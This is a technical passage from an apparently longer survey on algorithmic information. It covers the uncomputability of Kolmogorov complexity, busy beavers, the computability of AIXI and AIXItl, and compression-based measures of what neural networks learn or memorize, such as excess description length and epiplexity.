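A gain of 50 bits could still depend on the choice of reference machine, because if each of the two complexities can shift by 29 bits, their difference can shift by 58. Access to q does not protect AIXI from a dogmatic prior, which requires a difference of only about 10 bits. Leike and Hutter's construction can start from any universal prior, including one with access to q. The regret theorem of Ebtekar and colleagues concerns prediction, where a few dozen bits are a small, bounded loss.

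Using q makes the constants smaller, but the measure then describes an object or an agent only relative to q. Suppose a student learns a 500-bit rule from a textbook. The gain is about 500 bits if q is what the student knew before opening the book, but close to zero if q is the teacher's library, which contains the book. Both figures are correct, and the theory doesn't determine which to use.

For measuring learning, the natural choice of q is what the learner had beforehand, but this gives each learner a different scale. A student who already owned the textbook but had never opened it would gain almost nothing by reading it, while a classmate who borrowed a copy would gain 500 bits, although both could now apply the rule equally well. To compare them, an outsider has to choose a common q, such as everything the two students shared before the lesson. This q also has to stay fixed during the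 comparison. Ebtekar and colleagues note that a predictor from 1960 could not be expected to compete with one that has data from modern telescopes, so a record of the gain has to state whose background q describes and at what date.

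## What cannot be computed

Even with the reference machine and background information fixed, no program can calculate in every case how much an agent has gained. K itself is uncomputable, and a difference between two values of K is even harder to determine.

### The Berry argument

The proof comes from a paradox attributed to a librarian named Berry. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words" has only twelve words, yet it seems to define that very number. The trouble lies in the vague word "define". *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) replaces definitions with programs, which turns the paradox into a proof:

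1. Suppose a program computes K(x) for every string x.
2. Use it to build a second program. This one contains a number n, goes through all strings in order of length, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose complexity is at least n. Such a string exists, because only finitely many strings have programs shorter than n bits.
3. Call the printed string x. By line 2, K(x) ≥ n.
4. The second program prints x, so K(x) is at most that program's length. Storing n takes at most about 2 log n bits, and everything else takes a fixed number of bits, c. Hence K(x) ≤ 2 log n + c.
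5. Lines 3 and 4 give n ≤ 2 log n + c, which is false for large n. The program in line 1 therefore cannot exist.

If c were 10,000 bits and n were a million, the second program would be about 10,030 bits long, yet it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print.

*How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) points out that one can still compute K for some strings, and a program could store a table of finitely many correct values. But a program that never gives a wrong answer can answer for only finitely many strings. Otherwise some of its answers would be arbitrarily large, and the search in line 2 could use them to produce the same contradiction.

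*The normalized algorithmic information distance can not be approximated* (Bauwens and Blinnikov, 2020) includes a short proof that no program can approximate from below a lower bound on K that grows without limit. If one could, another program could run it until the bound for some string reached n, then print that string. This second program needs only on the order of log n bits, so for large n the string's complexity would be less than n, which contradicts the bound.

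For some strings, knowing the string barely helps in finding its complexity. The complexity of a million-bit string is a number that takes about 20 bits to write down. Bauwens and Blinnikov cite a proof that for every length n, there are strings x with K(K(x)|x) of at least log n minus a constant. A program given such a million-bit string x would still need almost all of those 20 bits as extra information to output K(x).

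### Approaching K from above

Upper bounds on K(x) are easy to find, because the length of any program that prints x is one. A systematic search finds tighter ones. It runs the first program for one step, then the first two programs for another step each, then the first three, and so on, so that a program that never halts doesn't block the others. Whenever a program halts with output x and is shorter than the best one so far, the search lowers its estimate to that program's length. It eventually finds the shortest program, and from then on the estimate equals K(x).

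There is no general way to tell when the shortest program has been found. Suppose the best program found so far is 3,000 bits long, and every shorter program has halted with some other output except one, which is still running. K(x) is 3,000 if that program runs forever, but lower if it halts after another trillion steps and prints x. Determining which will happen is a case of the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for all programs.

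### Chaitin's limit on proofs

Gregory Chaitin showed that mathematical proof can establish lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity only up to a fixed limit. A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules from which a program can list all the theorems. If such a theory is consistent and can verify any finite computation, then there is a number c such that the theory does not prove "K(x) > c" for any string x.

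The proof is the Berry argument again. A program can generate theorems until it finds one stating that some string has a complexity above c, and then print that string. Suppose the axioms, the rules and the search take 10,000 bits, and c is 10,030. Storing c takes about 22 more bits, so the program is shorter than 10,030 bits. If it found such a theorem, it would print a string x with K(x) < 10,030. This bound would also be provable in the theory, by following the program's computation, so the theory would contradict itself. A consistent theory therefore has no such theorem.

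By the counting argument from the beginning, fewer than one in 2^989,000 of all million-bit strings has a complexity of 10,030 or less. The theory can prove this, but it cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above 10,030.

Someone could flip a coin a million times and add to a formal theory the axiom that the resulting string s has complexity above 900,000. The axiom is almost certainly true, and it allows a proof that was impossible before. But the axiom has to spell out s, which makes the theory about a million bits longer, so the new theory still stays within Chaitin's limit.

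### Busy beavers

The busy beaver function shows the same obstacle in very small machines. Tibor Radó introduced it in 1962 as a simple example of an uncomputable function. Among the Turing machines that have n internal states and use only the symbols 0 and 1, some halt when started on a tape filled with zeros, and the rest run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes.

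If a program could compute S, it could solve the halting problem for these machines by running each one for S(n) steps. Any machine still running after that would never stop. S also grows faster than every computable function, because any computable function that stayed above S could be used as the time limit instead.

Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, studies a version of the busy beaver function defined by program length, in which B(n) is the largest number whose complexity is at most n bits. This version explains how long the search for shortest programs can take. Let T be the number of steps the search needs to find the shortest program for every n-bit string. Given n and T, or any number larger than T, a program could run the search for that many steps, read off the complexities, and print a string with a complexity of at least n. T and every larger number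 must therefore have a complexity of at least n, minus a term of the order of log n. Since B(m) has a complexity of at most m, the search takes more than B(m) steps unless m is nearly n, and no computable function of n bounds that number of steps.

For small n, people can still find S(n) by studying the machines one family at a time. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody knew whether another ran longer before halting. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that none does, so S(5) = 47,176,870, the first new value in over 40 years.

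There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines. The proof reduces them to 181,385,789 by treating machines as the same if they differ only in the names of their states or in rules they never reach. For almost all of these, computer programs called deciders determine whether the machine halts. A typical decider shows that a machine never halts by finding a set of situations that contains every situation the machine reaches, contains no halting situation, and cannot be left under the machine's rules. No decider worked for thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop. Contributors to an online collaboration wrote the whole proof in Coq, software that checks each logical step.

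Deciding which machines halt may already be out of reach at six states. Blanchard and colleagues describe a six-state machine called Antihydra that follows a sequence starting at 8, in which each even number x is followed by 3x/2 and each odd x by (3x − 1)/2. Antihydra halts if, at any point, more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones have appeared. A probabilistic estimate puts the chance of this below one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it never happens, and the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has been unsolved for decades. When the paper appeared, about 1,200 six-state machines were still undecided.

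One six-state Turing machine is known to halt, but only after more steps than a tower of powers of two (2^2^2…) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. There are 25^12 six-state machines, so about 56 bits are enough to specify one. The machine's running time therefore has a complexity of at most about 56 bits plus a constant, even though the number is far too long to write out in binary.

The value of S for larger machines may also be unprovable from standard axioms. A machine with 25 states halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so determining S(25) would in principle settle the conjecture. Another machine, with 748 states, halts only if ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, contains a contradiction. If ZF could prove the value of S(748), it could also prove that this machine is still running after that many steps and therefore never halts, which would prove ZF's consistency.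 Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out unless ZF is inconsistent.

### What this means for information gained

The information that x provides about y is K(y) − K(y|x). The search described above gives an upper bound on each term, but the difference between two upper bounds may be too high or too low. Suppose the best programs found so far have 1,200 bits for y alone and 900 bits for y given x, so the estimated gain is 300 bits. The true gain is only 10 bits if the true values are 700 and 690, but 1,100 bits if they are 1,200 and 100. The estimate falls whenever the search finds a shorter program for y alone and rises whenever it finds a shorter one for y given x.

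The search does give an upper bound on the gain, which in the example is at most 1,200 bits because K(y|x) cannot be negative. There is no comparable lower bound. A gain of more than c bits would require K(y) to exceed c, so a proof of the gain would also prove a lower bound on K(y). By Chaitin's theorem, no consistent theory can prove such a bound beyond a certain c. There is thus a fixed limit on how many bits anyone working in a given theory can prove an agent has learned about anything.

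A result about a closely related quantity confirms that the problem is not specific to this one method of estimation. The normalized information distance divides information distance by the larger of the two complexities:

e(x,y) = max{K(x|y), K(y|x)} / max{K(x), K(y)}.

By the symmetry of information, the normalized information distance is about 1 − I(x:y)/max{K(x), K(y)}. It is near 0 when either string contains almost all the information in the other, and near 1 when they share none. In *Nonapproximablity of the Normalized Information Distance*, Terwijn, Torenvliet and Vitányi (2009) prove that no program can approximate it from above to within (log n)/n, where n is the length of the strings, or from below to within 1/2.

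For million-bit strings, (log n)/n is only about 0.00002, so the first result excluded only very precise approximations. Bauwens and Blinnikov extend it to every error below 1/2. Such a result can't go further in general, because on a suitable reference machine the distance always lies between 0 and 1, so the constant guess 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2. For the same reason, the second result can be relied on only for errors below 1/2, and Bauwens and Blinnikov restate it that way. Estimates that improve from one side only are therefore no better in the worst case than always guessing 1/2.

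Their proof for approximation from below is another Berry argument. For every large n, some pairs of n-bit strings have a distance close to 1. If a program could approach the distance from below with an error of at most 0.4, its estimate for some pair would eventually rise above 0.5. Another program, given only n, could search for the first pair whose estimate does so. Each string of that pair would then have a short program given the other, because the other's length supplies n and the search finds the pair. The true distance would therefore be close to 0, and the estimate would be wrong by more than 0.4.

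Comparing a string x with itself is enough to show that no procedure can approximate the distance from above and converge to its exact value. The distance from x to itself is about a constant divided by K(x), so approximating it from above would mean approximating K(x) from below, up to a constant factor, which is impossible.

A program can still converge to the normalized information distance if its estimates are allowed to both rise and fall. Bauwens and Blinnikov prove that any such sequence of estimates must, for some strings of up to n bits, change direction at least on the order of n/log n times. For million-bit strings, this is about 50,000 times, up to an unknown constant factor. Even after the estimate has risen for a long time, there is no reason to believe that it will not fall again.

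### Levels of uncomputability

Quantities like these are limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate them with outputs that eventually settle, though no one can tell when they have. The arithmetical hierarchy sorts quantities that are harder to compute using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any given program halts. A machine with this oracle can compute every limit-computable quantity, because it can check whether the current output will ever change by more than a given amount. The next level contains quantities for which even this machine can only keep revising its output. The level after that requires a stronger oracle, which determines whether machines with the first oracle halt.

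A halting oracle may not be enough to decide whether a program writes output forever. For any given length, the oracle can determine whether the output will reach it, but there are infinitely many lengths to check.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) and its companion paper on knowledge-seeking place the universal prior and the ideal agents in this hierarchy. In the table, a near-optimal agent is one whose expected total is always within a small amount ε of the best possible, and "limit" means limit-computable.

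| Quantity or agent | Exact | Near-optimal | Source of the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| M(x) | from below | | more programs may still write x |
| M(next symbol given x) | limit | | ratio of two growing sums |
| M without programs that stop writing | one level above limit | | which programs go on forever |
| Best agent for a known, endless, computable environment | limit | computable | ties |
| AIXI, finite lifetime | one level above limit | limit | ties |
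| AIXI, endless life, original formula | two levels above limit | one level above limit | ties; which futures go on forever |
| AIXI, endless life, revised formula | one level above limit | limit | ties |
| Entropy and information seekers, finite lifetime | one level above limit | limit | ties |

A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) whenever one writes x. Predicting the next symbol a requires the ratio M(xa)/M(x). The estimates of both terms grow as the computation runs, so the estimated ratio can rise or fall, as can an estimate of information gained.

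Removing the programs that eventually stop writing would turn M into something closer to an ordinary probability distribution, but doing so requires knowing which programs those are. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine on which the result is not limit-computable. They also consider Solomonoff's alternative, which rescales the predictions at each step to sum to one, stays limit-computable, and predicts just as well as M.

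AIXI compares the expected rewards of its actions, which are limit-computable for a finite lifetime. But if two actions are exactly equally good, the estimates of their rewards may keep overtaking each other forever, so the choice may never settle. A near-optimal agent can avoid this by keeping its current choice until another action's estimate is higher by more than a small margin. Because the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching. The margin can shrink over time at any computable rate, so Leike and Hutter do not consider the restriction to near-optimal agents very serious.

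The extra level for an endless life comes from Hutter's original formula, which counts rewards only in futures that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1, after which the environment stops producing percepts, and another gives 0.01, after which the environment continues forever without rewards. The original formula favors the second action. The revised formula counts every reward until a future ends, so it maximizes expected reward. Because rewards are never negative, its sum never decreases as the agent looks further ahead, which puts the formula one level lower.

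Most of the levels in the table are upper bounds. Leike and Hutter show that, for some reference machines, even a near-optimal version of AIXI with the original formula is not limit-computable. Their results for the other versions are weaker, but none of those versions is computable for any reference machine.

That last proof is by contradiction. If some program computed AIXI's policy, an environment could run that program and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program predicts, and a reward of 1 forever once it does anything else. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's expected reward would approach 0. But as in the proof that AIXI stops exploring, the true environment always keeps at least its starting weight w, so departing from the policy would always be worth at least w, which eventually exceeds what AIXI expects from following it. AIXI would then have to depart from its own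 policy, which is impossible.

The knowledge-seeking agents maximize entropy or information gain instead of reward. Estimates of these quantities are also limit-computable, so the agents have the same difficulty with ties. Leike and Hutter do not expect the exact version of BayesExp, which alternates between seeking reward and seeking information, to be limit-computable. A version that uses near-optimal policies is limit-computable and still weakly asymptotically optimal.

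### Putnam's diagonal argument

No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, so none is a full substitute for the incomputable one. Putnam's argument for this comes from his 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Given any computable predictor p, a program can build a sequence one symbol at a time. At each step, it computes the probabilities that p gives to 0 and 1, and chooses a symbol to which p gives at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, yet p never learns to predict it.

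The sequence is hardly more complex than p, since a program for it needs only p and a few instructions. Because p loses at least 1 bit on each symbol, it loses at least a million bits on the first million. If p is 10,000 bits long, Solomonoff induction loses about 10,000 bits plus a constant on the same symbols.

A computable predictor might still learn all sufficiently simple sequences. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg asks whether such a predictor could be elegant as well as general. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, since otherwise it would have to learn its own diagonal sequence, which it cannot do. For large n, Chaitin's theorem rules out a proof that any particular predictor learns all these sequences, because that would also prove that the predictor's complexity is at least about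 n. Legg concludes that there are limits to how far mathematics can analyze prediction algorithms.

Sterkenburg shows that Putnam's argument applies to the predictions of the universal prior M, even though M itself only has to be approximable from below. Suppose a program could approximate M's next-symbol probabilities from below. It could then write ones until it finds that M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, write a 0 instead, and repeat. The sequence would be computable, so M should learn it, but every 0 would come where M gave a 1 a probability above 1/2. M's predictions are therefore only limit-computable. If one accepts all limit-computable predictors as legitimate methods, Putnam's original argument applies to them with a halting oracle added, and Sterkenburg finds the same at every level of the hierarchy.

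### Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide practice

Solomonoff suggested in 1997 that his theory could serve as a "gold standard" for practical systems. Leike and Hutter argue that such an ideal must at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary machine could approximate it and it would be useless. They designed the near-optimal agents to be limit-computable for this reason. An agent can also limit program length and running time, as Hutter's AIXItl does, and get closer to the ideal as those limits are raised.

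Sterkenburg doubts that this makes the ideal achievable. A forecaster has to stop calculating at some point and announce a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no computable rule decides, a computer could not carry out the forecaster's method. However high the cap, the approximation does not eventually learn every computable pattern, which is the one property that made the ideal attractive.

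He also argues that the advice to approximate Solomonoff induction rules out no computable method, because one can always choose a reference machine and a cap that make the method count as an approximation. The advice then amounts to considering as many hypotheses as possible, and he thinks researchers would do better to study the particular assumptions their methods inevitably make. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that without a principled way to select the machine, the theory is either subjective or useless as a guide to scientific inference.

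These objections are strong against using the ideal predictor to choose a method, but they have less force against using it to detect a method's shortcomings. Suppose a practical predictor's loss on some data is 800 bits, and a search finds programs that output the same data and have a combined weight of 2^(−500) on the reference machine. The ideal predictor's loss on that machine is then at most 500 bits, which is at least 300 bits less than the practical predictor's. No finite search can rule out such a shortfall.

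## Computable estimates of how much was learned

K is uncomputable, but any compressor gives an upper bound on it, because the decompressor followed by the compressed file is a program that outputs the original.

The bound can be far too high. Ordinary file compressors look for repeated passages and for symbols that are more common than others, so they need about a million bits for the first million binary digits of π, although a short program prints them. Another example is the output of a pseudorandom generator, a short program that stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. The string's complexity is at most the combined length of the seed and the generator. But if the generator is secure, no practical compressor can find this short description without being given the seed.

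A model that predicts data can also compress them. If the model gives the data a probability of p, arithmetic coding can encode them in about log₂(1/p) bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for text because the code's length can be calculated from the model's probabilities without writing out the code. However, decoding the data also requires the model, and a neural network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can take up more space than the data.

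### Coding while learning

Prequential ("predictive sequential") coding avoids sending the parameters. A sender and a receiver begin with identical untrained networks and the same training procedure. Both have the inputs, such as photographs, but only the sender has their labels. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction. The receiver decodes it, and both train their networks on it, so the networks stay identical. They repeat this for every label. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and a copy of the trained network.

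Suppose encoding eight labels takes 1.0, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 bits as the network improves, or 4.0 bits in total. The final network would encode each label in 0.2 bits, or all eight in 1.6 bits. The difference of 2.4 bits is an estimate of how much the network learned. On a graph of bits per label, it is the area between the curve and its final level.

By the symmetry of information, the complexity of the model roughly equals the complexity of the data and the model together, minus the complexity of the data given the model. In the example, 4.0 bits are enough to reconstruct both the data and the model, and 1.6 bits are enough to reconstruct the data from the model. Both figures are upper bounds, so their difference is again not a bound, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* points out. The difference overestimates the model's complexity if the data and the model have a shorter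 joint description, and underestimates it if the model allows a shorter description of the data than its predictions provide.

Two of the agents compared earlier illustrate these errors. The agent that recognized π has an excess of 10,000 bits, one for each digit it recorded before it found the program for π, although that program is only a few hundred bits long. The agent that stored 1,000 coin flips has an excess of zero, although its memory contains 1,000 bits.

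Slow learning also increases the excess, even when the network absorbs no more information. Suppose another network has losses of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits, ending at the same final loss. Its excess is 3.8 bits, even if both networks end up with identical parameters. For Solomonoff induction, the excess is at most about K(μ), but a practical learner has no such limit.

### Excess description length

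Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply prequential coding to fine-tuning, the further training of a language model on examples of a particular task. They define the excess description length, or EDL, as

EDL = (prequential code length of n labels) − n × (final model's average loss on new examples),

where the new examples come from the same source as the training examples. If the network that paid 4.0 bits also has a loss of 0.2 bits on new examples, its EDL is 2.4 bits.

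An older measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest average loss the network could reach with any parameters. If that loss were 0.1 bits per label, the surplus would be 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2 bits. EDL is never larger than the surplus, because the final model cannot do better on average than the best possible one. The lowest possible loss is usually unknown, whereas the final model's loss is easy to measure.

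Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is not negative on average if no training step is expected to worsen the model's predictions of new examples. Each label is new to the model when it is encoded, so the expected EDL is the sum of how much worse the model's predictions were at each step than at the end. Training too long on the same examples can violate the condition. If it made the network overconfident, with a loss of 0.6 bits on new examples, the EDL would be 4.0 − 4.8 = −0.8 bits.

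Some simple cases show what EDL leaves out. If the labels are random, a network can memorize them all without getting better at predicting new ones, and its EDL is about zero. If a network learns a rule that applies to 1 percent of inputs and saves 1 bit on each of those, it saves an average of only 0.01 bits per new example.

EDL can also be low when a network has learned only part of a task. Suppose a task involves 100 equally common concepts, and an example takes 5 extra bits to encode if its concept is new to the network. The first 10 examples take about 48 extra bits in total. Ten more examples would still take about 45 extra bits after the network has trained on those, because most of the concepts are still new to it. Its EDL is therefore only a little over 2 bits, although it has learned nearly ten concepts. By the formula Donoway and colleagues derive, EDL per example rises from 0.2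 bits at this point to a peak of about 1.5 bits after 179 examples, then falls to 0.5 bits after 1,000, when almost nothing is left to learn.

In other tasks, the model already has the ability and only needs to learn which kind of answer the user wants. The question "What is 2 + 2?" might call for "4", a description such as "a simple addition problem", or an equivalent expression such as "2 × 2". If the model assigns equal probability to these three kinds of answer, one example is enough to identify the right kind. The EDL is only log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but the model saves that amount again on every later question.

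Donoway and colleagues also claim that a label can provide more information about the correct rule than the label's own entropy. This is impossible on average, because the mutual information of two quantities cannot exceed the entropy of either, and it can happen only in rare cases. For example, if one of 1,024 equally likely rules gives the answer "yes" to a question, then a "yes" identifies that rule and provides 10 bits. But the answer is "no" 1,023 times out of 1,024, so the average is only about 0.011 bits.

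Donoway and colleagues distinguish eliciting an existing ability from teaching a new one by how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. It falls from the start when fine-tuning elicits an ability, because the first few examples provide most of the information, but rises at first when fine-tuning teaches a new one, as in the task with 100 concepts. They report that companion experiments on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters confirmed this pattern. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100.

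The pattern is easy to misread. In the task with 100 concepts, an experiment that started with 200 examples would show only the falling part of the curve, which looks like elicitation. EDL per example can also fall early while a model learns the answer format, such as beginning with "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself.

### What a limited observer can learn from data

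EDL measures a single training run, while epiplexity measures how much structure an observer with a given amount of computing time can find in a data source.

Let T be a limit on the number of computing steps. Consider all programs that can, within T steps, calculate the probability of any possible data and generate samples with those probabilities. From these, choose the program P that minimizes

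(length of P) + (average of log(1/P(X))),

where X is the data, usually a whole dataset. The length of this program is the epiplexity of X, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. As in the two-part descriptions used to define sophistication, the first part expresses the regularities and the second is the residue.

For coin flips, the best program is very short and nearly all the information is residue. The same is true of the output of a secure pseudorandom generator if the observer has only a practical amount of computing time. K, which ignores running time, is low for that output.

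The definition resolves three apparent paradoxes. One is that AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level from the rules alone, and its network contains megabytes of parameters, even though a short deterministic program should produce little worth learning if computation cannot add much information. The definition resolves this because running a program can create information for an observer with limited time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports an experiment in which networks received a random row of 64 black or white cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. At each step, a fixed rule, which takes only 8 bits to specify, determined each cell's next color from its own color and those of its two neighbors. Under rule 15, the networks soon predicted perfectly, so the data contained little information of either kind. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the information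 was all random. Under rule 54, they improved slowly throughout training, which gave a high epiplexity.

The symmetry of information implies that the order of the data does not matter. But order can matter to an observer with limited time, who may find it easy to multiply two large primes and hard to recover them from their product. In an experiment with chess games, some networks read the moves before the final position and others read the position first. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. With enough training, reading the position first led to higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had read the position first were better than the others at judging which side was ahead and about equally good at chess puzzles.

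A predictor can also learn more than the process that generated its data contains. A mystery writer can choose the culprit first and then invent the clues, while a reader who wants to predict the name has to work it out. A similar experiment used a random table of the probabilities with which each of eight symbols follows another. A program used the table to generate a sequence of 512 symbols, and the networks received the sequence with all, part or none of the table. With part of the table, they had to read the probabilities it gave and estimate the missing ones from the sequence. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than with the whole table or none of it, although the generating program did no estimation.

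More computing time can reduce epiplexity. Networks that directly predicted the result of rule 54, a cellular automaton, had to learn about the patterns that move across the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, networks that worked through the intermediate steps gave a shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. These networks had probably learned the short rule itself.

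One way to estimate epiplexity is to try different network sizes and training times, find the combination with the shortest total description, and take its prequential excess. A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student network on samples from a teacher network. Any typical sample will do, so the code doesn't have to record the randomness of a particular one. Each sample adds roughly the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's prediction and the student's to the code length. The resulting code rebuilds the student in a known amount of time. Prequential estimates were typically several times larger, but the two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly. Requential coding usually takes 2 to 10 times as long.

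Apart from a small constant, requential coding gives an upper bound on the student's description length, but not on epiplexity, which is the length of the best program. Suppose the best program has 500 bits and leaves a residue of 1,000 bits. If a search finds only a 300-bit program with a residue of 1,400 bits, its total of 1,700 bits is an upper bound on the best program's total of 1,500, but its length underestimates epiplexity by 200 bits.

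Web text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, when the estimates used 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations and networks of up to 160 million parameters. The images contained the most total information, but more than 99 percent of it was random, such as exact pixel values.

Language also has the highest epiplexity in an extrapolation to 10^25 operations and a trillion tokens, the word fragments or other units that a network processes. If computing time is not the limit, the extrapolation assumes that after D tokens the loss is still (D₀/D)^β above its lowest possible level, where D₀ and β depend on the kind of data. The area above the final loss is then

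β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

For β = 1/2, this is the square root of D₀ × D, so a hundred times as much data gives ten times the epiplexity. The formula uses the prequential excess, which also counts slow learning as structure.

Like sophistication, epiplexity is a property of the data, so it does not measure what an agent has discovered. A high value also does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for any particular task.

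### How many bits a network memorizes

A network that memorizes random labels has an EDL of about zero, so measuring memorization requires a different comparison. Morris and colleagues start from the algorithmic mutual information between a text x and a trained model, K(x) − K(x|model). Some of this information may be general knowledge. For example, a model that gives the correct value of 2^100 may have learned arithmetic instead of memorizing the answer. They therefore count as memorized only

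K(x|reference) − K(x|reference, model),

where the reference is another model that represents the general patterns in the data.

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small language models on random sequences, which have no general patterns to learn. Each sequence consisted of 64 tokens chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the dataset grew, the number of memorized bits rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25.1 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. That is about 3.65 bits per parameter, close to the overall estimate of 3.6. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average across model sizes only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

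For random sequences, the difference is a lower bound. The counting argument shows that the complexity of the sequences is almost certainly close to their length in bits, and the model's loss gives an upper bound on their complexity given the model. Subtracting an upper bound from a known quantity gives a lower bound. Better training might store more, so a model's capacity could be higher than 3.6 bits per parameter, but it cannot exceed the 16 bits that each parameter occupies.

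For real text, both terms are uncertain. Morris and colleagues use the reference model's loss for the first term and the smaller of the two models' losses for the second. If the reference model encodes a passage in 80 bits and the trained model encodes it in 50, the estimate is 30 memorized bits. The estimate is too high if the trained model has general knowledge that the reference model lacks. It is too low if the reference model has also memorized the passage, which is possible because its training data included the trained model's.

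Once a dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the model began to predict new text better. When given the beginning of a passage, models trained on the largest datasets reproduced the rest about as often whether or not they had been trained on that passage. Reproducing a text therefore does not prove that a model has memorized it.

### From short codes to good predictions

If short descriptions capture real patterns, models with shorter descriptions should do better on new data. Yang, Shi and colleagues investigate this in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) using prequential regret. Like EDL, it starts from the prequential code length, but it subtracts the final model's loss on the training labels instead of its loss on new examples. An agent that has memorized 1,000 coin flips has a regret of 1,000 bits and an EDL of zero.

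Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They compared each network's regret with its generalization gap, which is its loss on new examples minus its loss on the training examples. Networks with higher regret tended to have larger gaps, with a correlation of 0.92 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). An earlier estimate of the information in a network's parameters had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap. In another test, with 99 networks and 100 categories, regret again correlated strongly with the gap.

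Part of this correlation is built into the definitions, which imply that for n training examples

regret = EDL + n × (generalization gap).

Regret includes the gap as one of its terms, so the two would tend to rise together even if short descriptions had nothing to do with good predictions. This makes the result weaker evidence that a short description makes a model predict well. The result is still useful in practice because regret can be calculated without a separate test set.

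Yang and colleagues prove that average regret is at least the information that the training labels leave in the parameters, assuming a condition that they cannot check directly. The condition fails if the model fits the training data badly, or if it memorizes the labels so thoroughly that its parameters almost determine them. Three of the 99 networks had negative regret, which cannot be an upper bound on a description length. All three fit their training data badly.

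Yang and colleagues also use regret to derive a limit on the number of test errors, but as stated, the limit never excludes any outcome. Suppose a model is wrong about four of eight examples, and a random split puts four examples in the training set and four in the test set. The chance that all the errors end up in the test set is 1 in 70. The theorem excludes only outcomes less likely than a threshold, here below 1 in 140, so it allows the model to be wrong about every test example. The same holds for training and test sets of any size.

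The shortest description may also rely on a pattern that does not hold in other data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest two-part description, made up of the model and its total loss on the training examples. Suppose the task is to distinguish pictures of water birds from pictures of land birds. A 100-bit model that uses only the background has a loss of 0.6 bits per picture, and a 1,000-bit model that uses the bird's shape has a loss of 0.3. With fewer than 3,000 pictures, the background model gives the shorter description, although it fails when a water bird is standing on land.

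More data does not always solve the problem. A third model of 10,000 bits might reduce the loss to 0.2 bits per picture by also using clues to where each picture was taken. It would give the shortest description when there are more than 90,000 pictures, but it might fail on pictures from new places. The model that relies on shape gives the shortest description only when there are between 3,000 and 90,000 pictures. With very few pictures, memorizing them could give the shortest description.

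To test the theory, Marty and colleagues used handwritten digits with colors and watermarks correlated with the labels. They estimated each model's length by its prequential excess and used this to predict the dataset sizes at which networks would switch from one feature to another. The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, but the theory predicts an abrupt change because each of its candidate models uses a separate set of features.

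## Computable agents modelled on AIXI

AIXI's equation sums over every program and every possible future. An agent that runs on a real computer must leave most of them out, and what it can learn depends on which ones it keeps.

### AIXItl

Hutter proposed a computable version of AIXI called AIXItl, which uses only programs of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per action. These programs are policies rather than models of the environment. Each program takes the history as input and outputs an action and an estimate of the total reward its policy will earn from then on. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

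A program could be selected every time by attaching an enormous reward estimate to a useless action. To prevent this, AIXItl searches all proofs up to a chosen length in a formal system before it starts acting. It keeps a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates the reward that AIXI's mixture expects from the program's policy.

Suppose two programs are proven not to overestimate their reward. The first estimates 6 and would earn 6, while the second estimates 4 but would earn 8. A third estimates 10 but has no such proof. AIXItl takes the first program's action because its estimate is the higher of the two proven estimates, although the second program's policy is better.

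Hutter calls AIXItl effectively more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits. He is comparing the agents' estimates of their own reward. No program within the limits that has a short enough proof that it never overestimates its reward can output a higher estimate than AIXItl's, whatever the history. A program that acts very well but underestimates its reward, or lacks such a proof, can still earn more than AIXItl.

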